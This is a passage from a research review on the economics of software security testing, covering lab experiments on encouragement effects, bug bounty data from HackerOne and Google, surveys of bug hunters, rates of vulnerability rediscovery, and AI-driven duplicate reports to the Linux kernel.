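On joint projects, visibility raised first-stage effort by 9.5 percentage points instead of lowering it by 24. That increase is only borderline statistically significant on its own (p = 0.058), but the average increase over both kinds of project was 7.9 points (p = 0.029). Working jointly added 12.7 points (standard error 3.3).

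The effect of visibility did not differ detectably between joint and separate projects. According to the theory, it should have been 27 points lower on joint projects. Brütt estimates that it was 3 points higher on them, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −9 to 16, so the predicted difference lies well outside the interval.

**Biased updating.** Brütt asked the students for their beliefs after the first stage and found that they had revised them too little in response to effort without success. With visible effort on a joint project, their average belief was 29%, while Bayes' rule gave 21%. But they seem to have understood the discouragement effect. They became more pessimistic when they saw their partner work hard, worked less when they were pessimistic, and expected their partner to do the same.

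Students also seem to have expected their partners to react only slightly. Brütt's estimates imply that a student who raised her first-stage effort by 10 points expected her partner's later effort to fall by about 1 point. With correct updating and purely selfish partners, it would have fallen by about 5. Weak expected reactions can help explain why visibility did not reduce effort, but not why it increased effort.

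Students might have worked hard in the first stage so that others would reciprocate in the second. If so, a student who saw high effort in the first stage should have worked harder in the second than her beliefs about the project justified. Brütt found no such response when effort was visible. The students did not appear to expect reciprocity either, and their behaviour in a separate bargaining game did not explain the effect of visibility.

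**Leading by example and norms.** Brütt favours the explanation that visible work set an example and helped groups develop a norm of high effort. Students worked harder after seeing high effort in earlier rounds (p = 0.059), and effort varied less within groups when it was visible (p = 0.030). On separate projects, seeing a partner work hard made students slightly more optimistic about their own project, even though their partner's effort was no evidence of its quality (p = 0.055). They may have assumed that their partner understood something about the game that they had missed. This evidence is indirect because Brütt did not measure norms, and two of the three results narrowly miss the usual 5% significance threshold.

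### Strategic encouragement and social motives

A person who tests longer in a group may be acting on the encouragement effect, or may want to help the others or avoid looking lazy. The encouragement effect occurs even among people who care only about their own income.

The last stage of an experiment helps to separate these motives because participants can no longer influence later behaviour. In the second stage of Brütt's experiment, students on joint projects worked less than their own interest required, whereas students who cared about their partner's earnings should have worked more. When effort was visible, their average belief of 29% would have justified an effort of about 47%, but they chose 27%. General kindness therefore does not easily explain their high effort in the first stage, though dislike of risk may have hidden some kindness in the second. A wish to set an example fits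 somewhat better, because students with that motive have more reason to work early than late.

Players can set an example out of self-interest. Hörner and colleagues showed that self-interested players can sometimes sustain efficient testing if they respond to others' past behavior. Brütt rematched students within groups of six for 30 rounds, so each student met each of the other five about six times, without knowing who they were. A student who helped set a high standard of effort early on could have profited from it later. This differs from the encouragement effect because the others would be copying her effort rather than responding to her test results.

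None of these five experiments clearly shows someone testing past her own cutoff to bring out others' useful results. Boyce and colleagues used only two periods, so the effect could not arise in their experiment. Hoelzemann and Klein tested a model without it. Kwon's groups tested for longer than predicted, but for reasons the model leaves out, and Brütt's theory predicts discouragement. The experiment by von Essen and colleagues comes closest. Second players responded to information as the effect requires, but first players did not follow the distinctive pattern that would have shown they were counting on that response.

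A testing programme that hides results should weaken testers' effort if they continue because they expect to use one another's results. If they continue because their peers can see them working, a record of activity may help even when all findings stay confidential. Brütt's results give some support to this second explanation, since visibility raised effort even when partners had separate projects and one's work revealed nothing about the other's project.

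### How far the results apply to professional testers

The stakes in these experiments were small. In Boyce and colleagues' experiment, the wrong choice cost a student with $8 an average of 75 cents or 36 cents, depending on her partner. Students with $4 or $12 had more than $3 at stake and made far fewer mistakes. A researcher who gives up $2,000 a week may therefore follow her incentives more closely than the students did. She may also be less willing to set a good example, because doing so would cost her more. Investing full effort in one stage cost Brütt's students €2, and people who follow a norm at that cost may not follow it when it requires a month of unpaid work.

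Von Essen and colleagues gave prizes only to the top scorers, so competition might have affected how people played. They repeated the experiment with 54 people whom they paid for every point, and the results were similar, though both versions involved small sums.

Most subjects were students who signed up for an hour or two and were then given a task. Professional testers chose this work, and some have stayed in it through long periods without a find. They may be more patient than students or enjoy the search more. They can also learn from details that these games leave out, such as an odd error message that suggests a flaw is near. The students usually knew the odds or the number of places to search, while a tester has to guess both.

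The experiments were also too short to test patience, on which the encouragement effect depends. Brütt's projects lasted two stages, and von Essen and colleagues' players had one move each. Hoelzemann and Klein allowed many more decisions, but these were only seconds apart. No subject faced a delay like that of a security researcher, who may wait three months for a developer to release a fix before learning what somebody else found.

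The largest gap between these experiments and security research is in how people are paid. In Brütt's experiment and the treasure hunt, both partners gained in full from a success by either of them. In the urn experiment and Hoelzemann and Klein's game, one person's success took nothing from another's earnings. Volunteers who audit a library they all use are in a similar position, but competitors for a single bounty are not. In an earlier version of the treasure hunt paper, von Essen, Huysentruyt and Miettinen (2017) note that the encouragement effect disappears among self-interested players if only the finder benefits. With a treasure worth 700 points, the first player would then gain nothing from the second player's search, and her own search would still cost 300 points for an expected return of 175. If players care about each other's earnings, the effect returns, but only for a much narrower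 range of treasure values.

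## Bug bounty records and surveys of security researchers

Bug bounty records cover people who look for real flaws in real products. But companies and platforms keep these records to pay researchers and fix flaws, so the entries contain little information about effort.

### What the records leave out

In bug bounty records, the entry for a paid report usually gives the finder's account name, the date and the amount. The company also knows which reports it rejected, which were duplicates and how severe each flaw was, but publishes only part of this. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) uses data from the public pages of HackerOne, one of the largest bounty platforms. The data include dated payments for 35 public programmes. Another 45 public programmes did not publish detailed rewards, and HackerOne did not disclose how many invitation-only programmes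 it ran.

Entries in bug bounty records do not show how long anyone worked. A researcher who spends four weeks on a file-sharing product and finds nothing leaves no entry. Neither does someone who considers the same product but chooses another because they expect too many rivals.

Bug bounty records also omit some of the flaws researchers find. Two of the bug hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed said they might keep a possible flaw to themselves rather than argue about whether the programme covered it. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) cites a HackerOne survey of 1,698 of its top researchers, in which nearly a quarter had withheld a flaw because they feared legal trouble from a company without a disclosure policy.

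Suppose a programme's testers work a total of 1,000 hours in its first month, and the programme pays for 20 flaws. In the second month, it pays for 10. Any of the following could explain the drop.

| Explanation | Hours worked | Valid reports | Duplicates | Paid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The easy flaws had gone | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Testers found the same flaws as each other | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
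| Half the work moved to a newer programme | 500 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Testers waited for others to publish | 500 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A list of bounty payments would look the same whether researchers were finding the same bugs as others, working less, leaving for a newer programme or waiting for somebody else's write-up. A count of duplicate reports would reveal the overlapping finds, and logged hours would show whether researchers had worked less. Neither measure would reveal the other two.

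### How finds decline

Maillart and colleagues' data cover HackerOne from its start in December 2013 to February 2016. Most programmes received a burst of reports within weeks of opening. After that, the typical number of finds fell roughly in proportion to t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme gets about a third as many finds in its sixteenth week as in its first, and about a fifth as many in its fifty-second. Some programmes departed from this pattern. Twitter's, for example, received reports at an almost constant rate.

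Individual researchers' finds within one programme fell off much faster. The number of researchers who made a kth find was proportional to k^(−1.85), so about one in 70 of those who made a first paid find in a programme made a tenth. Their total rewards grew as k^1.40, too slowly to make up for the decline. Across all programmes together, about one researcher in eleven reached a tenth find. Maillart and colleagues conclude that each researcher finds what their particular skills and mindset can reveal in a product, and then does better to look elsewhere.

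That may well be right, but the decline has at least two causes that the data cannot separate, because the paper's model treats a researcher who chooses to stop the same as one who searches and fails. The curve also suggests that researchers differ a great deal. It implies that 28% of people with one find in a programme make a second, while 84% of those with ten make an eleventh. If everyone ran out of flaws in the same way, the share who continue would not rise like this. More likely, many people send one report and leave, while a small group of skilled or committed researchers stays. The curve does end, though the paper puts the limit at about 40 bounties in its text and about 400 in a figure caption.

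Programmes with more researchers received more finds per researcher. Total finds grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10 ± 0.03, so a programme with twice as many researchers received about 2.14 times as many finds, or 7% more per person. In the earlier contest calculation, by contrast, each extra searcher lowered everyone else's chance of a reward.

Maillart and colleagues suggest that researchers influence and attract one another. If so, one person's testing leads others to test, which is one condition for the encouragement effect. But a product with many flaws would produce the same pattern without that influence, since it would attract more people and give each of them more to find. The count of researchers also seems to come from the payment records, which leave out everyone who searched and found nothing.

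### When new programmes open

If researchers look for fresh targets, existing programmes should receive fewer reports when new ones open. Maillart and colleagues tested this with 1,212 monthly observations, allowing for each programme's age, popularity and average bounty. In their simplest estimate, each existing programme received about 1.2 fewer reports in a month for every new programme that opened that month, with a standard error of 0.3.

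They found that newer programmes lost the most, although they had expected older ones to. When they allowed for fixed differences between programmes, the loss was about 1.2 reports for a programme that had just opened, and it shrank to nothing after about 16 months. Perhaps the researchers who move quickly to new programmes had already left the older ones.

Sridhar and Ng object that causation could run the other way, because companies may open programmes when existing ones are receiving many reports. That alone would make new programmes coincide with more reports, so it does not easily explain a loss of reports. It could explain one if companies responded late and opened their programmes just as a busy period was ending.

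Sridhar and Ng used HackerOne's own data from August 2014 to January 2020, which included private programmes and more than 50,000 valid reports. To address the timing problem, they predicted how many programmes would open from the number of data breaches made public in the previous nine months. News of breaches may lead companies to start a programme regardless of what is happening on the platform. But it might also draw more people into bug hunting, which would distort the estimate.

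They found no statistically significant effect of new programmes on reports to existing ones, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Their estimate for ten new programmes in a month is 0.7 fewer reports for each existing programme, with a 95% interval from about 2.2 fewer to 0.9 more. A drop of 2.2 would be large, because the median programme received only four valid reports a month. An earlier Stanford version, *Hacking for Good*, concluded that new programmes do reduce reports to existing ones, so the result seems to depend on details of the data or method.

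Even a firm estimate would be weak evidence of how testers respond to each other, because the number of reports reflects two opposing effects. A new programme gives a researcher a better alternative to her current product, but it also draws rivals away from that product, which gives her a reason to stay.

### Google's reward increase

In July 2024, Google made the first substantial change since 2013 to the rewards in its main bounty programme. It raised the maximum for the most sensitive targets from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the least sensitive ones unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), whose authors are all affiliated with Google, compares the 18 months before the change with the six months from July to December 2024.

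Over the two years, 487 researchers reported 957 distinct flaws to the main programme and a cloud programme that split from it in October. For comparison, Wang and colleagues used two other Google programmes, for abuse and open-source software, whose rewards stayed the same. In these, 199 researchers reported 367 flaws, and few of them also worked on the main programme.

After the increase, the main programme received 12.9 more flaws a month (95% interval 3.9 to 22.0), a rise of roughly 37%. The comparison programmes showed no significant change, though they received only about 15 flaws a month between them, so a moderate change would have been hard to detect.

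The evidence that higher rewards caused the rise in the total is weak. Wang and colleagues estimated a sudden jump of 10.1 flaws a month in July 2024, but the interval runs from 8.0 fewer to 28.2 more. Their estimated change in the monthly trend was also not significant. In an appendix that leaves out flaws in Google's cloud products, they found no overall increase.

The evidence is stronger for the most valuable flaws. The table shows the rise for three overlapping groups. Elasticity is the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average reward that Google actually paid.

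| Type of flaw | Rise per month | p-value | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the most sensitive targets | 3.0 | below 0.001 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High or critical severity | 5.5 | 0.023 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 3.2 | below 0.001 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

Flaws in the most sensitive targets also rose significantly in July 2024, by 2.3 a month (p = 0.028). The jump in exceptional reports narrowly missed significance (p = 0.067), and the jump in severe flaws was far from significant (p = 0.418). The elasticities are very uncertain because the numbers are small. Exceptional reports, for instance, rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Google's staff assign these labels, so a change in how they classify reports would look the same as a change in what researchers find.

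Sridhar and Ng had estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for all valid reports on HackerOne, so a 10% higher bounty brings 1% to 2% more reports. They warn that this estimate is probably too low because they could not account for the severity of the flaws. The two studies are compatible if higher rewards mostly change which flaws people look for.

Researchers who had taken part before the reward increase accounted for a larger share of the flaws in the most sensitive targets and of the exceptional reports. The number of researchers joining each month hardly changed, but a small group of these newcomers found far more in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of the most productive newcomers had come from another Google programme. Wang and colleagues suggest that the higher rewards may have attracted more skilled people, made newcomers work harder, or drawn researchers away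 from other companies.

They also distinguish professionals from people who come across flaws while using Google's products for other reasons. Professionals rely on the income, so they should respond more to rewards and to the risk that a rival will report first. The models of competition probably describe professionals better than they describe the more numerous incidental finders.

A higher reward also affects how much competition a researcher expects. In the earlier contest calculation, tripling a $10,000 prize raises the most worth spending on a search from $1,660 to about $4,990 if the number of searchers stays at five, but only to about $2,920 if it doubles to ten. The Google estimates combine the attraction of higher rewards with the deterrent effect of any extra competition researchers expected. Wang and colleagues counted each flaw once, so their figures do not show whether duplicate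 reports increased.

Other factors could have affected the results. Flaws in the most sensitive targets can take months to find, and the supply of flaws varies as Google releases new code. Wang and colleagues know of no major reward changes at competing companies during the period, but they could not check every programme or the brokers who buy flaws for other uses. They ended the main analysis in December 2024, before AI tools became common in bug reporting.

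### What bug hunters say

Surveys can cover expectations, which payment records cannot show. Between May and December 2019, Akgul and colleagues asked 56 bug hunters to list everything that affected their work. They grouped the answers into 54 factors and asked 159 hunters to rate each one on a seven-point scale. They also interviewed 24 people. Most of the 159 probably came from the 586 hunters whom the team contacted because each had a public report from the first half of 2020.

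The team converted the ratings into scores for comparing factors within the same question. The chance that a hunter prefers a factor with score a to one with score b is a/(a + b). By these scores, hunters prefer money to learning 53% of the time and money to reputation 80% of the time.

| Question | Highest scores | Selected lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a programme | Scope 0.156; reward 0.120; table of bounties 0.117 | Saturation 0.047; public disclosure 0.027; age 0.023 |
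| Benefits of bug hunting | Money 0.191; learning 0.170; enjoyment 0.140 | Reputation 0.048; non-monetary rewards 0.013 |
| Obstacles | Poor responsiveness 0.130; disappointing responses 0.120; unclear scope 0.082 | Duplicates 0.078; limits on disclosure 0.041; legal threats 0.028 |

Saturation is the number of reports a programme has received or the number of hunters working on it. The interviews suggest that hunters care more about each other's work than saturation's low score might imply. Eleven people judged a programme's saturation by its age, and twelve preferred newer programmes. Nine thought that private programmes had fewer hunters. Three said that a narrow scope, meaning a short list of products they may test, leaves more hunters on each target. Hunters who choose a programme for its wide scope may therefore be avoiding rivals as well as looking for more code to examine.

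Not all interviewees tried to avoid rivals. Six preferred older programmes, partly because these have more experience with reports and more public information. One thought a younger programme would have fewer published reports to learn from. Other people's past work can therefore attract testers as well as deter them.

Six interviewees blamed duplicate reports on companies that take too long to fix flaws, since other people can keep finding a flaw until the company fixes it. Three said duplicates mainly affect easy flaws, and two avoided the kinds of flaws they thought were popular with others. One interviewee said, "Duplicates are always the thing that you just have to get used to." Four wanted companies to add them to the original report, even if they weren't paid, as proof that someone else had found the flaw first. With that proof, a tester would also know that going unrewarded did not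 mean she had chosen a poor target.

Poor responsiveness was the highest-rated obstacle, and 30 of the 56 people in the first survey mentioned it. Interviewees variously meant a slow first reply, severity rating, payment or fix. While a hunter waits, she does not know whether she was the first to report the bug, so she cannot easily judge whether to keep looking at the same product. Some interviewees would accept late payment if the company kept them informed.

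Bug bounty hunters gave little weight to whether a programme allowed them to publish the flaws they found, but they rated access to reports of flaws published by others as the third most useful feature of a bounty platform. Eighteen of the 24 interviewees said they learned from such reports, and four said people could try the same flaw on other programmes.

Others' results are therefore useful to testers, which is one of the conditions for the encouragement effect. Publication may also lead others to test. Sridhar and Ng cite HackerOne's own finding that researchers become much more active on a programme once it begins to publish reports. But a hunter can read reports from hundreds of programmes whatever she does herself. She has little reason to spend another week on one product in the hope of getting more reports, and none of the interviewees quoted by Akgul and colleagues describes doing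 so.

The survey also reached few people who had given up bug hunting. Someone who quit after three duplicate reports in a row was unlikely to answer, so the scores may understate the obstacles that drive people away.

### Changes since the survey

*A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024) describes two surveys of open-source maintainers, with 51 and 90 respondents, and interviews with 17. The maintainers valued private disclosure and the visibility that reports brought to their projects. Their main complaints were the pressure to review reports and hunters who cared more about money, or about getting an entry in the public catalogue of flaws, than about improving software. They also wanted platforms to provide more information about hunters' reputations, though hunters themselves had ranked reputation near the bottom of their list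 of benefits.

The growth of AI-generated reports has since made reviewing harder. According to *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), many of these reports look convincing but contain invented evidence, and maintainers can spend hours disproving them. Some maintainers now screen reports before reading them in full. Wang and colleagues add that the load on reviewers sometimes reached a critical level in 2025. Some programmes have since closed, as a later section describes.

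Hunters already considered slow replies their worst problem in 2020, and more invalid reports probably make replies slower. A valid flaw may then stay open longer, which gives rivals more time to find it. AI tools also help hunters search, so hunters may now expect more competition for any flaw these tools can find. Both changes suggest that duplicates matter more today than their score in the survey implies, but only a new survey of hunters could confirm this.

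### How to measure the response to others' testing

Measuring how testers respond to the work they expect from others requires a log of hours and a change in that expectation that is unrelated to the quality of the target. None of the studies in this section has both. Maillart and colleagues, and Sridhar and Ng, observed new programmes opening, but not new testers joining a programme, and they had no data on hours. Wang and colleagues studied a change in rewards. Akgul and colleagues asked about hours, and just over half of their 159 respondents reported working ten or fewer a week, but the answers do not refer to particular programmes.

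A bounty platform could run such a study by assigning similar products at random to four groups, telling the testers in each group what to expect, and logging their hours for four weeks. It would pay every finder in full so that newcomers didn't reduce existing testers' payouts.

| What the platform announces | What a difference from the first group would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nobody new will join | (comparison group) |
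| Five testers will join in week five and share their results | Fewer hours: free riding |
| Five will join and share their results, but only if somebody finds a flaw by then | More hours: encouragement, or another motive |
| Five will join on the same condition, but keep their results private | More hours: another motive, such as recognition |

If testers worked longer when they expected newcomers who would share their results than when they expected newcomers who would not, the difference would measure the encouragement effect. The platform would stop measuring before any newcomers arrived, so they could not have affected the result by finding flaws first or causing duplicate reports. Repeating the study with a reward only for the first report would show how much competition changes the difference.

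A study that measured effort by counting reports instead of hours would have to be very large. In Sridhar and Ng's most detailed model, a programme's monthly total typically differs from the prediction by about ten reports. The median programme receives four reports a month, so a study would need nearly 10,000 monthly observations in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change from that number. Sridhar and Ng's whole dataset has about 3,800 monthly observations. Hours are likely to vary a good deal too, but each tester would provide a figure every week, even when she found nothing.

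## How often different testers find the same flaw

Bounty records seldom show how long anyone worked, but developers' bug trackers often show when two people reported the same flaw. Rediscovery, in which two or more testers separately find the same flaw, matters to a tester because a programme that pays only for the first report pays nothing for a duplicate. Frequent duplicates may also mean that testers search in similar ways, in which case one more tester adds little to what the group finds, as the earlier calculation with identical attempts showed.

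### What the rediscovery rate counts

The rediscovery rate is the share of recorded flaws that at least two parties found separately within a certain period. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) calculate the rate by dividing the number of flaws with at least one duplicate report by the total number of flaws. If one of ten recorded flaws has a duplicate report, the rate is 10%, no matter how many more people report that same flaw.

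A tester's risk of going unpaid is instead the share of reports that are duplicates. That share is 9% (1 of 11) in the first case and 52% (11 of 21) in the second.

The rate of duplicate reports also depends on how long the counting lasts. Counting usually stops when the developer releases a fix, because few people report a flaw that is already public. A developer who fixes flaws within a week will therefore record fewer duplicates than one who takes three months, even if testers behave the same way.

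The rediscovery rate also depends on which flaws are counted. Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform, told Herr and colleagues that testers rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws, but 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two severity tiers.

Vulnerability records omit some duplicate discoveries. In 2014, a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other. OpenSSL credits only the Google researcher in its list of vulnerabilities. Many developers also don't record a duplicate when an outsider reports a flaw their own staff had already found.

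Other errors make the rate too high. In the first version of their study, Herr and colleagues put the highest yearly rate at 19.6%. They had counted some duplicates generated by Google's automated testing system, and some that came from the same person reporting a flaw twice. After they removed these and rechecked the data, the highest yearly rate was 16.3%.

### Rescorla's question and Ozment's reply

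Interest in rediscovery grew out of a dispute over whether finding flaws does any good. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, pointed out that publishing a flaw tells attackers about it, and that many users are slow to install the fix. Let C_pub be the damage from attacks after publication, and C_priv the extra damage if attackers find the flaw first and exploit it in secret. Publishing costs C_pub for certain. Keeping quiet costs C_priv + C_pub if attackers find the flaw later, which happens with probability p_r, and nothing if they never do. Publishing therefore reduces the expected damage only if

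p_r(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, p_r must be above 50%.

To estimate p_r, Rescorla assumed that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next, reasoning that different researchers examine different parts of a program, so their finds should be mostly independent. Under that assumption, rediscovery is rare if a product has far more flaws than anybody will ever find. Rescorla studied 1,391 flaws from a public database and could not rule out that finding them had left the supply of flaws as large as before. On the reading of the data most favourable to flaw-finding, finding half of the flaws would take about two and a half years.

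In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment disputed both parts of the argument. People found 39 flaws in one version of the operating system OpenBSD in 30 months. Ozment tried 17 statistical models, and the two that fitted the data acceptably implied that only about 4 or 11 flaws remained. Later work with more data showed that the number of remaining flaws was falling, but more slowly than this.

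Ozment measured rediscovery using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which credited finders for 182 flaws. In 14 cases (7.7%), two or three people had found the same flaw independently, which Ozment confirmed from their published reports or by email. The true figure is probably higher, since Microsoft may not have credited every finder. In a later dissertation, Ozment called the evidence for rediscovery strong but anecdotal.

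A rediscovery rate of 7.7% is too high to ignore, but it doesn't refute Rescorla's conclusion. With p_r at 7.7%, publishing reduces the expected damage only if secret attacks do more than 12 times as much damage as public ones. However, Ozment's figure covers only the time Microsoft took to prepare each fix, typically a few months. A flaw that nobody reports can go unfixed for years, so p_r should be higher than 7.7%.

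For testers, the more important part of the dispute is whether all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose a product has 1,000 equally findable flaws and two people each find 20. On average, they will have 0.4 flaws in common. If 960 of the flaws were instead too hard for anyone to find and the other 40 were equally easy, the average would be ten. Ozment lists several reasons why testers might find the same flaws. They may use similar tools, the security-critical part of the product may be small, or somebody may have just published a new type of flaw that everyone then looks for.

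### Larger studies

Herr and colleagues collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from the records of four projects. Testers rediscovered 12.7% of the flaws overall. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for the Firefox browser, 21.9% for the Android operating system and 3.5% for OpenSSL. The OpenSSL rate is based on only two duplicates, neither of which is Heartbleed.

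The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, studied how often outsiders find a flaw that its holder keeps secret. Its report, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), used data on more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) that a private group had held at some time between 2002 and 2016. Others had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws after a year and, according to The Intercept (2017), 40% over the full 14 years. If p_r is 40%, Rescorla's condition for publishing holds when secret attacks do more than one and a half times as much damage as public ones.

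Jason Healey of Columbia University told The Intercept that the RAND study counted only flaws that became public, whereas critics of stockpiling worry about flaws that several governments or criminal groups hold secretly. The blogger hboeck objected that nobody could know the true rate without seeing what every group had found. Uncounted secret finds can only add to the overlap, so it seems best to treat RAND's 5.7% as a minimum for this set of flaws.

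The largest of these studies, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* by Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), covers 25,358 reports for Chromium, the browser on which Google bases Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a different person reported it again, and separated stable releases, which the public uses, from development releases, which mostly testers use.

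| Study | Flaws studied | What counts as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 credited Microsoft flaws | Another independent report before the fix | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 mostly severe flaws in four projects | Another party's report, usually before the fix | 12.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | More than 200 secretly held exploits | Others find and disclose the flaw within a year | 5.7% |
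| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, stable and development releases | A different person's report | 8.6% and 4.3% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, stable and development releases | A different person's report | 9.3% and 12.4% |

Part of the gap between the RAND rate and the others comes from differences in the flaws studied. The private group chose flaws it could exploit and wanted to keep, and these may be harder to find than an average reported flaw. Browsers also attract many testers, and their makers pay bounties, which should raise the rate at which different testers find the same browser flaw.

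Testers can rediscover harder-to-find flaws more often if there are more testers or the flaws take longer to fix. Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws in Chromium's stable releases are harder to find than those in its development releases, although testers rediscovered the stable-release flaws twice as often. In stable releases, 1,297 outsiders reported flaws and developers took an average of 81 days to fix one, compared with 198 outsiders and 12 days in development releases.

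In both browsers, a second report of the same flaw was most likely within a few days of the first. The chance then fell quickly but stayed above zero for a long time. Atefi and colleagues take this as a sign that a few flaws are easy to find, while many others may stay hidden for years. It could also mean that something, such as new code, prompts people to search at the same time.

One researcher's published finds can prompt others to look in the same place. Herr and colleagues mention two well-known researchers whose repeated finds in one Microsoft component would have led most observers to look there too. They point out that such later finds are not strictly independent. The first condition for the encouragement effect is that visible success leads others to test, so the same process may also produce some duplicates.

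### What duplicates cost a tester

About 15% of all Chromium reports and 21% of Firefox reports were duplicates. These shares are higher than the rediscovery rates partly because one flaw can have many duplicates. The Chromium rediscovery rates also leave out nearly half of the reports, because the records did not clearly assign them to one type of release.

In the report's first example, a find is worth $20,000 to the researcher, and she stops testing after five weeks without one. If 15% of her finds are unpaid duplicates, a find is worth $17,000 on average. Her cutoff belief rises from 0.26 to about 0.34, so she stops after three or four weeks. If half of her finds are duplicates, a week on a product she knows is good would earn her $2,000, the same as her client pays, so she would have no financial reason to test.

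The Chromium average may not apply to an independent researcher, because it includes reports from Google's own staff and tools. It also combines different types of flaw, and Atefi and colleagues found that testers rediscovered some types much more often than others. They also found that outsiders and staff reported significantly different types. A researcher who works differently from the staff can therefore expect to duplicate fewer of their findings, although she may still find the same flaws as other outsiders who share her methods.

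### When many testers use the same AI tools

Accounts from 2026 suggest that AI tools have made duplicates more common, at least in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The developer Willy Tarreau said in *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026) that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and was now receiving five to ten a day. He said that most of the new reports were correct, and that cases of two people finding the same bug now occurred every day, which had never happened before.

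In May, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reported. According to new kernel documentation, bugs found with AI surface among several researchers at once, often on the same day. Torvalds told people who find a bug with AI tools that somebody else has probably found it too, Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* reported.

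These are impressions, not measured rediscovery rates, and the people who handle the reports differ about the cause. Torvalds blamed identical tools, but Tarreau, in the fuller quotation in Willison (2026), said that the two finders used "(possibly slightly) different tools".

The growth in reports could explain much of the increase in duplicates. The list went from two or three reports a week to roughly 50, about 20 times as many. If testers found flaws at random from a fixed supply, the number of pairs of reports about the same flaw would grow with the square of the number of reports, or about 400-fold. Duplicates would go from about one a year to about one a day, even if testers' tools had not become more alike.

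To separate the two causes, a developer needs to count distinct flaws as well as duplicates. Suppose a product has 1,000 flaws. Testers with different tools each have a 2% chance of finding any given flaw, independently of each other. Testers with the same tool each have a 20% chance of finding any given one of the 100 flaws it can detect, and no chance of finding the other 900.

| Testers | Reports | Different flaws found | Rediscovery rate |
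|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with different tools | 200 | 183 | 9% |
| Twenty with different tools | 400 | 332 | 18% |
| Ten with the same tool | 200 | 89 | 70% |

Doubling the number of testers doubles the rediscovery rate, but the group also finds many more flaws. When ten testers switch to the same tool, the rate rises much more and they find only half as many flaws as before. Tarreau's figures are for reports, so they don't show whether the kernel has gained testers or its testers have switched to the same tool.

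The timing of duplicate reports is better evidence of a shared cause. If people searched independently and a flaw stayed open for a month, only a small share of duplicates would arrive on the same day as the first report. Frequent same-day duplicates suggest that something prompted several searches at once, such as the release of a new AI model. But new code could also prompt them, and Atefi and colleagues found clusters of duplicates in data ending in September 2022, before these tools were widely used.

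A controlled comparison would show more clearly whether AI tools lead testers to the same flaws. Several testers would search the same code for the same length of time, some with the same AI model and others with different models. If pairs who shared a model found many more flaws in common than pairs who didn't, the tools would explain the extra overlap. The comparison would need to include repeated runs of one model, because its results can vary.

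What a tester should do about duplicates depends on their cause. If they come from the number of people searching, she can avoid them only by choosing a less crowded product or searching sooner. If they come from shared tools, she can stay with the product and search in a way the tools don't. Other people's failures to find flaws with a common tool should then discourage her less. In the last row of the table, those failures are evidence about the 100 flaws the tool can reach, but tell her almost nothing about the other 900.

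### When developers cannot fix what testers find

Even a tester who finds a new flaw may contribute little if the developer has no time to fix it. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) argues that automation has made fixing flaws, rather than finding them, the scarce part of the work. A product's security then depends on its remediation coverage, the share of known flaws that the developer fixes before release.

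Sistany's main evidence is Verizon's data on how organisations that use software handle flaws listed by the US cybersecurity agency CISA as already under attack. These organisations fully fixed 26% of such flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and left 16% untouched, up from 12%. Their workload from these flaws grew by 78%. They closed the cases they reached about as quickly as before, but reached a smaller share.

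These organisations mostly had to install existing fixes, while developers have to write new ones. Sistany acknowledges this difference and knows of no comparable figures for developers, so the paper's central claim about developers remains untested.

AI might also make flaws easier to fix. Sistany cites research systems that produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in some benchmarks. According to the paper, however, most of the effort goes into checking for side effects, adapting the fix to older versions and getting customers to install it. That is plausible for large products, but Sistany knows of no published breakdown of the effort that would settle it.

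If the argument is right, each extra tester helps the developer less, but may still help. Suppose a developer can fix 20 flaws a month and chooses the most damaging ones, and that the damage a flaw would do is spread evenly between zero and $10,000. If testers find only ten flaws a month, the developer can fix one more, which prevents $5,000 of damage on average. If they already find 40, one more helps only if it is among the worst 20, and even then it replaces another flaw the developer would have fixed, so the average benefit falls to about $1,220.

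Even this may be too high. Sistany argues that developers tend to start with flaws that are cheap to fix and leave those that would require redesigning the product, which are often valuable to attackers. A record of unfixed flaws is also worth stealing. But a tester can still add a good deal by finding a flaw early in development, when it is cheaper to fix, or by helping to fix it. According to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026), the Linux kernel's maintainers now want evidence that a bug is reproducible and, ideally, a tested patch.

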